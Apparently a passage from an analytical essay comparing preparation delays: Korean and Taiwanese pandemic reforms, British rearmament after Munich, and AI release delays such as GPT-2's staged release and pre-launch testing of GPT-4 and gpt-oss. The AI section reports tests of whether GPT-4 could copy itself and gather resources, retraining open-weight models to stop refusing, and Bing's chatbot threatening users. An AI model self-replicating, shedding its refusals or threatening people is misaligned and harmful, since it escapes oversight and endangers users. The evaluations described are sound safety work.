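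The government then gave itself legal power to approve unlicensed tests in an emergency. It also expanded the disease control agency, which began meeting regularly with private experts. The agency gained a round-the-clock operations centre staffed by full-time epidemiologists. During MERS, people had not known which hospitals were safe, so a new law required officials to disclose information about outbreaks. *Comparison of the efficacy of COVID-19 responses* adds that an exception to the privacy law let officials use personal data during an epidemic. Contact tracers could then check card payments and phone locations instead of relying on a patient's memory.

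Officials first used the emergency power in 2016, for MERS and Zika tests. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025), written by staff at the disease agency, reports that it took about 60 days to approve Zika tests and prepare private laboratories to run them. In 2020 the same steps took ten days. Some of the difference may reflect urgency, since Zika was less of a threat to South Korea, but the staff could also reuse the procedures they had written in 2016.

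On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known coronavirus cases, officials called more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and promised fast approval for a working test. Dawn's *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), a reprinted Reuters investigation, compares what followed with events in the United States.

| | South Korea | United States |
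|---|---|---|
| First emergency approval | 4 February, for a company's test | 4 February, for the government's test |
| Wider use of other laboratories | 47 medical institutions begin testing on 7 February | Regulators relax the rules on 29 February |
| Tests by about 17 March | Over 290,000 | About 60,000 |
| Tests per million people | About 5,700 | About 180 |

South Korea and the United States approved their first tests on the same day, but the United States fell behind early because its kit had a faulty component and most other laboratories could not use their own tests without approval. Fortune reported that only 12 American laboratories could test for the virus until late February.

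The American laboratory responsible for the CDC's first COVID-19 test kit mainly studied SARS and MERS. It had two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The laboratory had no written procedure for making test kits and sent them out before finishing its quality checks.

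Kim also blames the origins of the two countries' emergency laws, each of which prepared for a repeat of that country's last emergency. Congress wrote the American law after the anthrax letters of 2001, mainly to get drugs and vaccines to people quickly. In 2020 the emergency declaration made it easier to develop treatments but subjected hospitals' own tests to more scrutiny than in normal times. South Korea's law covered tests but not vaccines, and Kim links this to the country's later delay in authorising COVID-19 vaccines.

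Because a test approved in a week could have been wrong, South Korean officials compared early results with those from government laboratories, and private laboratories had to pass a proficiency check. The new capacity was ready when an outbreak appeared at a church in Daegu on 18 February. Officials tested almost all of its 10,000 or so members in the area, and about 40% were positive. New cases across the country peaked at 909 in a day and fell below 100 about two weeks later.

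### Later waves

Early success gave Taiwan less reason to hurry with vaccines. When the Alpha variant spread there in May 2021, only about 1% of people had received a dose. Deliveries had been slow, and many eligible people saw little need for a vaccine while the virus was almost absent, an example of the prevention paradox. Deaths rose from 12 to more than 800 by the end of August. The more contagious Omicron variant then overwhelmed containment, and by early 2023 COVID-19 had killed more than 15,000 people in Taiwan.

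South Korea had recorded over 30 million cases and 34,000 deaths by February 2023, according to *The experience and reflections of GC labs as an independent clinical laboratory*. That is about 660 deaths per million people, roughly a fifth of the American rate. Testing and tracing had delayed most infections until after vaccination. Some reforms were also incomplete. Early in the pandemic, *COVID-19 in South Korea* noted that the country had not built the planned specialist hospitals for infectious diseases and that the disease agency was still not independent of the health ministry.

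### The vaccine research that paid off

Coronaviruses use a spike protein on their surface to enter cells. The spike changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell, and a spike made for a vaccine can change shape too early. The body may then make antibodies that fit the later shape and do little to prevent infection.

In 2017 Pallesen and colleagues reported a way to hold the MERS spike protein in its earlier, "pre-fusion" shape. They substituted proline, an unusually rigid amino acid, for two neighbouring amino acids in the protein's chain, near the point where the spike refolds. *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, a review from before the pandemic, reports that the altered spike produced stronger antibodies against a wider range of MERS strains than the natural one.

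The same change worked in other coronaviruses, including the one that causes COVID-19. *Cavity-Filling Mutations as a Strategy to Stabilize Prefusion Viral Fusion Proteins* reports that in that virus, the change raised the temperature the spike could withstand by about 10 °C, and cells produced three to five times as much spike. Most approved COVID-19 vaccines use the change, according to *Proscan*.

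The fastest of these vaccines also relied on earlier research into mRNA, which carries instructions that cells follow to make a protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering some of mRNA's building blocks greatly reduced the inflammation it caused. Other researchers developed tiny fat particles to carry it into cells. Moderna, an American company, was already working with government scientists on a MERS vaccine when Chinese researchers published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine about nine weeks later.

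It is hard to say how much time the spike research saved. AstraZeneca's vaccine used an unmodified spike and still protected people, so vaccines would have existed without the proline change, but they would probably have been less effective.

Research on SARS vaccines, by contrast, stalled for lack of money. Brenda Hogue, a virologist at Arizona State University, put her vaccine aside when funding fell in 2008, according to Undark's *For Experts Who Study Coronaviruses, a Grim Vindication* (2020). A Texas team had a vaccine ready for human trials in 2016 but could not find the money, according to Texas Monthly's *Inside the Frantic and Frustrating Race to Develop a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020). Nobody knows whether it would have protected people against COVID-19, but trials would have shown whether such a vaccine was safe. The work was not entirely lost, since the team's institution, Baylor College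 of Medicine, later contributed to two COVID-19 vaccines.

The research that continued was useful against many viruses, so scientists could fund it with grants for diseases that still worried people, whereas a SARS vaccine was useful only against a disease that had disappeared. But someone still has to turn general methods into products. MERS, for example, has no approved vaccine, according to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*. Funding for coronavirus vaccines has also fallen again. Fleming, Smith and colleagues found that grants surged after 2020 and then declined steeply, especially in the United States.

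### Was it preparation or luck?

Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed to ordinary travellers. This makes it easier for both to control who enters, but Britain, also an island, still suffered badly. South Korea also kept admitting most travellers from China and controlled a large outbreak at home. New Zealand complicates the case for crediting the SARS reforms, because it had hardly experienced SARS and still kept deaths very low in 2020. However, it used a strict national lockdown, which Taiwan avoided. For an island that acted early, preparation may have done more to limit the disruption of keeping the virus out than to make keeping it out possible.

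A small number of early cases could explain Taiwan's success, but not South Korea's. Italy's and South Korea's outbreaks began at about the same time, but by mid-March 2020 more than 1,000 people had died in Italy and 67 in South Korea, according to the World Economic Forum's *Italy and South Korea were hit by coronavirus outbreaks* (2020). This comparison exaggerates the effect of testing, because many of the infected church members in Daegu were young, while Italy's patients were older and the virus had probably spread unnoticed for longer in Italy.

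Trust in government probably also helped in 2020, but some of that trust may have resulted from the reforms. During SARS, outpatient visits in Taiwan had fallen by 14% as people lost confidence in hospitals, and South Koreans had criticised their government's secrecy over MERS.

Comparing South Korea's outbreaks in 2015 and 2020 holds its borders and much of its culture constant. Private laboratories began testing about two to three weeks after the first case in both outbreaks. In 2015 they lacked approved tests and the outbreak was already near its peak, whereas in 2020 they had approved tests and started 11 days before the Daegu outbreak came to light. Because the viruses differed, the comparison is better evidence of how much the reforms helped testing than of how many lives they saved.

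Canada's experience shows that suffering an outbreak does not guarantee lasting preparations. SARS killed 44 people there, mostly around Toronto. Ontario held a public inquiry, and the federal government created a public health agency, which came to manage the national emergency stockpile. In 2019 the agency threw out two million N95 masks that had expired five years earlier, according to Plant's *Trudeau promises stockpile policies overhaul to prevent waste* (2020). CTV News' *Decades-long issues with PPE supply sent feds scrambling at onset of pandemic* reports that Canada's auditor general later found that the agency had no process for deciding how much to stock and did not track the expiry dates of some items. The agency had ignored years of warnings about these problems, according to CJME.

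Taiwan kept its stockpiled masks usable by rotating and tracking them, but Canada did not. Both had SARS in the same year, so the time since the outbreak cannot explain the difference. Taiwan also had a lasting reason to maintain its stock, because it was close to China, distrusted Chinese information and had no seat at the World Health Organization. The masks explain little of the difference in deaths, since most Canadians who died in the first wave lived in care homes.

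More money has not solved Canada's upkeep problem. Ontario kept buying protective equipment at pandemic levels after demand fell. Since 2021 it has written off more than a billion items that cost C$1.4 billion, and it is now burning expired stock, CHCH reports.

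## When the opponent has the same time: Britain and Germany after Munich

Unlike health officials preparing for an epidemic, Britain in 1938 faced an opponent with plans of its own, Germany, which was arming in the same months. On 30 September, in Munich, the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. The Czechoslovak government had no part in the talks. It gave up about a fifth of the country without fighting, according to The New York Review of Books. In March 1939 Germany occupied Bohemia and Moravia, the Czech heart of what remained. On 3 September, after Hitler invaded Poland, Britain and France declared war.

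Defenders of the agreement later said it had given Britain an extra year. John Slessor, a senior planner at the Air Ministry in 1938, wrote of a "breathing space" in which British defences began to catch up with Germany's power to attack. But Churchill, as Langworth notes, thought Britain and France had been better prepared to fight in 1938.

The argument mixes three separate questions: whether Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain was trying to gain time, whether Britain used the time it got, and whether Britain was stronger relative to Germany by the end of it. Chamberlain could have gained time without meaning to, and Britain could have used it well and still fallen further behind Germany.

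### What Britain gained

The crisis gave Britain an unplanned test of its defences. In late September 1938 the government deployed much of its air and coastal defence. *The Eve of the War* (Collier, 1957), a chapter of the official British history, reports that only five of the 29 fighter squadrons had modern aircraft, and their guns did not work above 15,000 feet. Some anti-aircraft guns had the wrong ammunition. Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that patrolled the sea, needed officers' wives to help keep its communications running.

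The table compares Britain during the Munich crisis with Britain at the outbreak of war. Most of the figures are Collier's. The figures for aircraft deliveries and for guns and searchlights in 1938 come from official records. *Aftermath of Munich* (Grimwood, 1996), a thesis on British rearmament, reproduces those records.

| | Autumn 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter squadrons ready to mobilise | 29 | 39 |
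| Squadrons with Hurricanes or Spitfires | 5 | 26 |
| Aircraft delivered per month | 198 (January–September 1938) | 627 (January–August 1939) |
| Fighters delivered per month | 25 (same months) | 110 (same months) |
| Radar | Partial cover from the Wash to Dungeness | All 20 main stations working |
| Heavy anti-aircraft guns | 334, of which 44 modern | 695, of which 425 modern |
| Searchlights | 1,430 | 2,700 |
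| Barrage balloons | 142 | 624 |
| Army divisions for France at the start of a war | 2 | 4 |
| Conscription | No | Yes |

About half the aircraft were trainers and other miscellaneous types, so the monthly totals overstate the growth in fighting strength, though Britain needed the trainers to prepare pilots for new squadrons. In September 1939, Anti-Aircraft Command still had only about a third of the heavy guns that the government had approved, and no radar station could yet track low-flying aircraft.

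### How much of this was due to the year after Munich

Most of the improvement in air defence came from programmes begun before the Munich agreement. British scientists showed in 1935 that radio waves could detect an aircraft, and the Air Ministry ordered its first Hurricanes and Spitfires in 1936. In the spring of 1938, months before the agreement, the government told the Air Ministry to order practically every aircraft industry could build, with factories working double shifts. The first Spitfire squadron received its aircraft that August, according to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1938*. David Jordan, writing in the RAF's journal, argues that Britain developed its air defences carefully throughout the interwar years.

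After Munich the Cabinet approved another 3,700 fighters and let the Air Ministry order half of them at once. The American military historian Williamson Murray (2014) calls the six months after Munich a "wasting period". He points out that the Cabinet increased the number on order only by extending a two-year contract to three years, so the factories had no instruction to work faster. Collier, by contrast, writes of new energy and reports that output of Hurricanes and Spitfires ran about a quarter above forecast in late 1938 and early 1939.

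The delay after Munich gave Britain time to build more fighters, but most of them came from decisions the government had made before it. Factories delivered 1,019 fighters between October 1938 and August 1939. Monthly deliveries rose from 40 in September 1938 to 107 in February 1939. The Cabinet had approved new orders only in November, so few if any of the fighters delivered by February can have come from those orders.

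Even that credit may be too generous. If war had begun in October 1938, the factories would have kept working, probably with more urgency. Britain would have started the war without the 1,019 fighters, but it would have built them within eleven months unless German bombers had stopped production.

Some useful changes did begin after the crisis. The Air Ministry gave fighters priority over bombers and converted some Blenheim bombers into fighters, which equipped seven squadrons by the outbreak of war. It set up six repair depots, so badly damaged aircraft no longer had to go back to the manufacturer. It also created units where new pilots finished training before joining a squadron. The number of air-raid wardens and other civil defence volunteers doubled from half a million to a million. Most of these changes could be made within the year because they used existing aircraft and people.

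The army had longer lead times and started later. Chamberlain did not want to send a large force to fight in Europe again, and he resisted increases in the army's budget until late February 1939. By then the government feared that Germany would invade the Netherlands, and that France might not help Britain unless Britain promised more troops. Chamberlain also opposed creating a Ministry of Supply to decide between the services' competing demands on industry, because he thought it would lose industrialists' cooperation and harm the economic recovery. He gave way after Germany occupied Prague and officials told him that firms were waiting 50 to 60 weeks for machine tools. The ministry was not fully working until 1 August 1939, a month before the war.

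Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026) describes a wider reluctance, with some politicians fearing that rearmament would create an overpowerful state or ruin the public finances. Defence spending rose from 2.5% of national income in 1935 to 3.8% in 1937 and kept growing, but Britain introduced conscription and set up the supply ministry only after March 1939. When Chamberlain and his chancellor objected to the cost of a larger army, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, replied that he would rather be bankrupt in peace than beaten in a war. In May 1940 Britain was still forming its first armoured division in France.

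### What Germany gained

Germany had the same eleven months and also took over most of another country's weapons and industry.

| | Autumn 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured (panzer) divisions | 3 | 6 |
| First-line aircraft | 2,847 | 3,609 |
| Submarines | 36 | 57 |
| French divisions for each German division in the west | 5 | 2.5 |
| Fortifications facing France | At an early stage | Almost complete |
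| Czechoslovak divisions on the other side | 30–35 | None |
| Soviet Union | Allied to Czechoslovakia by treaty | Non-aggression pact with Germany |

The aircraft and submarine figures come from Grimwood. The western front figures come from *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda, 2022), which draws on Murray's 1984 book about the change in the balance of power. Pischedda also cites an estimate that Germany raised 32 new divisions between the spring of 1938 and the summer of 1939, some of them before Munich. This brought Germany level with France, which had started with 1.4 times as many divisions.

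Hitler claimed that his forces had seized 2,175 guns, 469 armoured vehicles and more than a million rifles in Czechoslovakia. A Czechoslovak source gives a figure of only 630,000 rifles. Grimwood estimates that the haul could equip at least 15 infantry divisions. Murray says the army used it to equip four infantry divisions and the Waffen-SS divisions that later fought in France. Germany sold many of the weapons to Balkan countries for foreign currency to buy raw materials, which may partly explain why it equipped fewer divisions than Grimwood's estimate.

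Germany benefited from the Czechoslovak factories for longer than from the captured stock. The large Czechoslovak arms firms, including Škoda, employed about 150,000 people, and their tanks were better than most German models of the time. Three of the ten panzer divisions that attacked France in May 1940 used Czech tanks. Germany also obtained metals, including 18,500 tons of copper, and about 25 tonnes of gold that the Czechoslovak national bank, under German pressure, transferred from London to Berlin.

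Germany would probably have captured some of this in a war in 1938 too, so its gain from the delay is the difference between taking Czechoslovakia intact and taking it after a battle. Murray expects that fighting would have destroyed much of the stock, damaged the factories and inflicted serious losses on the German army. Czechoslovakia had mountains and modern forts along its border, and it mobilized more than a million troops within five days in September 1938, according to The Smart Set's *Before It’s Too Late*. Munich gave Germany most of the forts, so Czechoslovakia could not defend itself six months later.

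France had been counting on the Czechoslovak army, with its 30 or more divisions, to hold German divisions in the east. After losing that ally, France asked Britain for a larger force, and Britain raised its promise for the start of a war from two divisions to four. Poland, which had joined in taking Czechoslovak territory in 1938, was on the Allied side in 1939 and had a large army. But it had older equipment than Czechoslovakia and flatter country to defend, and it fell in about five weeks.

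The Soviet Union's change of sides is harder to attribute to Munich. In 1938 it had promised to help Czechoslovakia if France did so first, but the two countries shared no border, and nobody knows how much help it would have sent. In August 1939 it signed a non-aggression pact with Germany, and it then supplied Germany with raw materials, which weakened the British naval blockade. Munich gave Stalin a reason to distrust the Western powers, which had excluded the Soviet Union from the conference. But he had other reasons for the pact, including the Polish territory Hitler offered him, and the Western powers might have prevented it by negotiating better in the summer of 1939.

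Britain went to war in 1939 with a more united country and empire than it would have had in 1938, a gain that neither table shows. According to Grimwood, every self-governing dominion except New Zealand opposed a stand against Germany in September 1938, but their governments had changed their minds by January 1939. In Britain, the occupation of Prague persuaded many people that Hitler would not keep any agreement.

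### The limits of the German economy

Germany was rearming under economic strain. In October 1938 a German defence committee reported that continuing the mobilisation past 10 October would have caused an economic catastrophe. Hitler demanded a fivefold increase in the air force that month, which German industry had no prospect of achieving. In January 1939 he cut the armed forces' allocation of steel by 30% and of aluminium by 47%, because Germany needed to export more to pay for imports.

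In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the economic historian Adam Tooze argues that shortages of foreign currency and steel were holding back German arms production by 1939 while British and French production was speeding up, so Hitler had a reason to fight before his lead shrank. Aircraft production figures fit this argument. Germany built 5,235 aircraft in 1938 and Britain built 2,827. In 1939 Germany built 8,295 and Britain 7,940, and in 1940 Britain built almost 50% more than Germany.

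Both governments also put resources into the wrong things. The German navy prioritized battleships over submarines, and the air force delayed a promising bomber by insisting that it be able to dive. The British Cabinet postponed heavy bombers to save money.

A longer delay might therefore have suited Britain better than the one it got. Germany took Czechoslovakia, its largest gain, within six months, and could not make a similar gain again without risking war. Britain's factories were reaching full speed as the delay ended. But Hitler chose when to invade Poland, so Britain could not decide how long the delay would last.

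### Absolute and relative gains

Defenders of Munich have an answer to the charge that Germany was arming too. In *Britain’s 1939 Defences*, a press report from 1953, one of them puts German strength in modern aircraft in September 1938 at three units and Britain's at one. If each side then added one unit, the odds against Britain would fall from 3 to 1 to 2 to 1:

*Odds = (opponent's strength + what the opponent adds) ÷ (own strength + what one adds)*

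*Before: 3 ÷ 1 = 3*

*After: (3 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2*

The arithmetic is correct. A weaker side can benefit from a delay even if the stronger side builds just as much, because Germany's lead stays at two units but matters less against a larger British force. The result depends on how much each side adds, and the example assumes equal amounts. With these starting figures, Britain's odds improve only if Germany adds fewer than three units for each British one. More generally, the weaker side has to grow faster in percentage terms.

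Whether Britain did so in the air depends on how aircraft are counted. Pischedda combines two historians' figures and finds that the German air force grew by 179% between October 1938 and September 1939 and the RAF by 91%. If Germany began with a 3 to 1 advantage, those rates would have widened it to about 4.4 to 1. Grimwood's count of first-line German aircraft grew by only 27%, which, combined with the same 91% for Britain, would have narrowed the advantage to 2 to 1. The German growth rates are too far apart to be measures of the same thing. One source may have counted only aircraft fit to fly, and another all those on strength.

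Sources also differ on how ready the German air force was in 1938. Murray says that barely half its aircraft were fit for operations that summer. Collier's table for 26 September shows more than 90% serviceable, though fewer than two-thirds of the bomber crews were fully trained. Preparations for the planned attack on Czechoslovakia may have improved readiness, but they can hardly explain the whole difference.

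Pischedda thinks British leaders looked mainly at their own progress, a mistake psychologists call competition neglect. People asked whether they drive better than average tend to answer the easier question of whether they drive well. Similarly, a minister deciding whether to postpone a war may ask whether the country will have more fighters next year, but forget to ask how many bombers the enemy will have. Pischedda distinguishes this from miscalculation, in which leaders compare the two sides but get the answer wrong.

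One episode fits his explanation well. Murray reports that a minister, Oliver Stanley, asked how the balance would look if Britain gave up Czechoslovakia and had to fight a year later. He asked so late that the chiefs of staff never finished a study, and the Cabinet never discussed it. A brief military assessment at the time did say that it would be better to fight in six to twelve months, but Grimwood calls it hasty. In February 1939 an MP asked Chamberlain about an American estimate that Germany was building 500 military aircraft a month and Britain 250. Hansard (1939) records that Chamberlain would not accept the figures and said the government discouraged such comparisons in the public interest. His answer is weaker evidence, because a prime minister may avoid a comparison in public that he makes in private.

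### Did Chamberlain mean to buy time?

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders used appeasement to buy time for rearmament. They define appeasement as a series of one-sided concessions meant to avoid war at least for a while. Its purpose may be to settle an opponent's grievances for good, to calm a lesser threat while dealing with a greater one, or to gain time for arming and finding allies. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi danger and expected a confrontation. The leaders believed that Germany had pulled ahead militarily by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade.

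Three scholars replied to them in *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s* (Barros, Imlay and colleagues, 2009), and other historians have offered evidence against their view. Grimwood concludes that Chamberlain's main aim was to prevent a war, not to postpone it. Four days after the Germans entered Prague, Chamberlain wrote to one of his sisters that he never accepted that war was inevitable. The historian Tim Bouverie told History Hit (2019) that ministers urged Chamberlain to speed up rearmament after Munich and that he refused because he believed he had brought back peace. Chamberlain's adviser Horace Wilson also warned that changes in defence policy might provoke Germany.

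The political scientist Christopher Layne, whom Pischedda discusses, argues that Chamberlain wanted time to build an air force strong enough to deter Germany, so that Britain would not have to fight at all. This version fits more of the evidence because it would explain why Chamberlain supported fighters and anti-aircraft guns while opposing a large army. It explains less well why he was content to let fighter production continue at the rate already planned.

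Chamberlain's aims before Munich probably included gaining time to rearm, but afterwards he seems to have acted more like a man who hoped he would not need it. His motive does not change how many fighters Britain had in September 1939, but it helps explain why the army's preparations started five months late, since a government that hopes a danger has passed has less reason to spend money on it.

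### Air defence and a war on land

Whether the delay left Britain better off depends on the war one imagines. The case for Munich is strongest if that war is a German air attack on Britain. Crossland, in *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis*, argues that the country was not ready for an air war in 1938, and the figures support him. Collier's table lists 1,040 serviceable German bombers. Britain had five modern squadrons that could not fight at high altitude, incomplete radar, and no stored reserve of fighters.

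Murray replies that Germany could not have used those bombers effectively against Britain. Germany did not yet hold airfields in Belgium or France, so the bombers would have had to fly from Germany, too far for German fighters to escort them. Even in 1940, from bases near Calais, the fighters could barely reach London. German doctrine also required the air force to support the army first, and in 1938 the army would have been busy in Czechoslovakia. One German air staff officer thought his force could inflict only pinpricks on Britain.

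If Murray is right, Germany could not have mounted a Battle of Britain before defeating France, whichever year the war began. The value of the extra fighters then depends on how long France would have held out. If every event had come a year earlier, France would have fallen in June 1939. British factories had delivered 1,051 fighters between January 1938 and June 1939, compared with 3,199 by the end of June 1940. Germany would also have had fewer and older aircraft, and wartime urgency might have raised British output sooner. Even so, Britain might well have lost, in which case Munich saved it.

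But France would have been much less likely to fall in 1939 if the war had started in 1938. Germany had three panzer divisions in 1938, all with light tanks, and in 1940 it needed ten to break through. It would first have had to fight its way through the Czech defences, with few divisions to spare for the French border. Murray concludes that the war would have been hard, but that it would have ended in the collapse of the Nazi regime and been less destructive than the war that began a year later. A long war would also have suited the Allies, since they controlled the sea and Germany was short of oil, rubber and most metals.

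Murray is too sure of how a war in 1938 would have ended. He concedes that France would hardly have attacked, so the thin German defences in the west might have gone untested while Czechoslovakia fell. The French army was as unprepared for fast armoured warfare in 1938 as it was in 1940, and the French air force was in worse condition than it was in 1940. The German gains after Munich also did not make France's defeat in 1940 certain. France alone had about 3,000 tanks to Germany's 2,400, and it lost partly because its commanders used them badly. Better equipment for the British force might also have helped, as Grimwood argues, since two British tank battalions briefly alarmed the advancing Germans near Arras.

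On land, though, almost every change during the year favoured Germany. The Allies lost Czechoslovakia's well-equipped army of at least 30 divisions. Germany doubled its armoured divisions and finished its western fortifications, while Britain added two divisions to the force it could send at once. The delay clearly left Britain worse off on land, although historians cannot say by how much. It improved Britain's air defence position if Germany could have bombed Britain's cities heavily soon after a war began in 1938. Otherwise the gain was small, because Britain could have built most of the same defences while France and Czechoslovakia were fighting.

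The evidence therefore supports Murray on the overall balance, mainly because Germany needed a victory on land before it could seriously threaten Britain from the air. Chamberlain's government feared a sudden "knock-out blow" against London and judged its progress largely by its defences against one. It greatly improved those defences, but the delay weakened the alliance that was keeping German airfields away from the Channel.

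### The officers' plot

Some people think the Munich agreement also lost a chance to remove Hitler. In September 1938 a group of German officers and officials, among them Hans Oster of military intelligence, discussed seizing Hitler if he ordered the attack on Czechoslovakia. Michael McMenamin argues that Hitler's triumph at Munich stopped the plot, according to the International Churchill Society. A successful plot might have prevented the world war.

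In *Munich Agreement*, McEnchroe asked the historian Joe Maiolo whether the plot was a credible alternative. For it to work, Britain and France had to stand firm, Hitler had to order the attack anyway, and the officers had to carry out their plan and win the support of the rest of the army. If each step had an even chance, the plot would have had a one in sixteen chance of success. Nobody knows the real odds, and the officers never had to show whether they would act. The British government had heard from opponents of Hitler in Germany that summer, but it could not safely have risked war on their promises.

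## Release delays used to study or repair an AI model

Unlike Britain after Munich, an AI company that holds back a finished model can choose how long the delay lasts, at least until another developer builds something equivalent. OpenAI has held back models several times since 2019, and in June 2026 the US government led Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks. The companies spent most of this time learning what their models could do or making them harder to misuse, and did much less for the people whom misuse might harm.

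### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and produce abusive posts in bulk. At first OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the rest. According to MIT Technology Review, it adopted a "staged release" only in May, under which it would publish larger and larger versions.

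| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | Announcement and paper |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample outputs from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | First report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the delay was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI arranged for four universities and institutes to study the unreleased versions. Negotiating the legal terms took up some of the nine months, and by November only two of the four had results that OpenAI used in its decision.

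One of these was Cornell University, where Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article and asked people whether they believed the result. People found the best samples, picked by the researchers, credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter version and about 75% for the two larger versions, roughly the same as the real articles. A second study, which produced the scores in the table, selected samples with an automatic filter, which is closer to how a spammer would work. The score rose by 0.65 points between the second and third versions but only 0.19 between the third and fourth. OpenAI cited this small gain over the version already public as a reason to release the full model. Kreps and McCain also found that people who noticed factual errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

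Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. Each of the four resulting models could write propaganda consistent with its ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text, but it almost never flagged human writing, so if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a group of accounts, an investigator would have had good reason to suspect the whole group.

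OpenAI also tested detectors of its own. A simple one, based on the frequency of words and word pairs, was right 88% of the time for text from the smallest version and 74% for text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A better one reached about 95% on the largest version. OpenAI thought this was still too low for a detector to work alone. Suppose, for example, that a website receives 10,000 reviews, of which a machine wrote 100, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 95 of the machine's reviews but also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about five in six of the reviews it flags are genuine.

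OpenAI watched online forums where people had organised disinformation. Some members discussed using GPT-2, mostly for spam and fraudulent emails, but the talk had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI found nobody writing the code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge they could not observe governments or skilled criminal groups.

### Replications and the charge of exaggeration

Other people began to copy GPT-2 within months. A student at the Technical University of Munich built a version but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Two researchers from Brown University published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that it was possible. By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Withholding the model for the last two or three months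 therefore probably kept very little from anyone capable of misusing it.

A leak can cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a website before it published the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

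Some AI researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and called the decision a publicity stunt. The absence of misuse during the nine months cannot settle this, because the delay might have prevented it. The period after November provides better evidence, because anyone could then download the full model, and no large disinformation campaign that depended on it came to light. If the delay had been preventing serious misuse, some should have appeared once it ended. The critics were probably right about GPT-2 itself, but OpenAI could not have known this in February, and it delayed the release partly to practise for more capable models.

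Another objection was that withholding a model also keeps it from defenders. The developers of GROVER, a similar model that writes fake news, found that it was the best detector of its own output and argued for releasing such models. OpenAI's results partly contradicted them. Its 95% detector was built on a different, smaller model, and this kind of detector did better than one built on a version of GPT-2 of the same size. Defenders needed samples of GPT-2's writing more than the model itself, and OpenAI had published those samples in May. This gave defenders six months to train detectors before the full model came out, which was probably the delay's main benefit to people outside the company.

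### GPT-4 and the open-weight models of 2025

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to the GPT-4 technical report, more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons spent part of that time looking for dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and resources without help. The model could not do so effectively, but the testers did not have the final version.

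This time OpenAI also used the experts' findings to change the model, by writing new training examples such as refusals to explain how to make dangerous chemicals. It also had a copy of GPT-4 grade answers against written rules, then rewarded the model in training for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In OpenAI's tests, the released GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for prohibited content. Some of that improvement would have come without a long delay, because the same kind of training also makes a model follow instructions well enough to sell.

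OpenAI also asked forecasters whether launching GPT-4 would make rival companies hurry. They expected that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, but the company went ahead with the launch. Microsoft had already been running a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine since February. The chatbot threatened and insulted some early users until Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

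A secret release delay gives a company time to work on its model but doesn't warn the public. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on the day it released the model. Its testers and a few business partners had months to prepare, but schools, banks and government agencies had no official notice. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI described GPT-2's abilities nine months before the full release.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed, for the second time that summer, the release of its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The first delay was for research reasons, but this time its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to run more safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were released, Samaa TV reports. A company can strengthen the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers after release, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing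 requests.

OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker would, rewarding it for success instead of refusal to make it as capable as possible at tasks related to biological weapons and hacking. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), reports that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. The retrained version was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI released the models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. It had already removed some dangerous material from the training data, so the delay mainly produced evidence that release was acceptable, rather than a repair.

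### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

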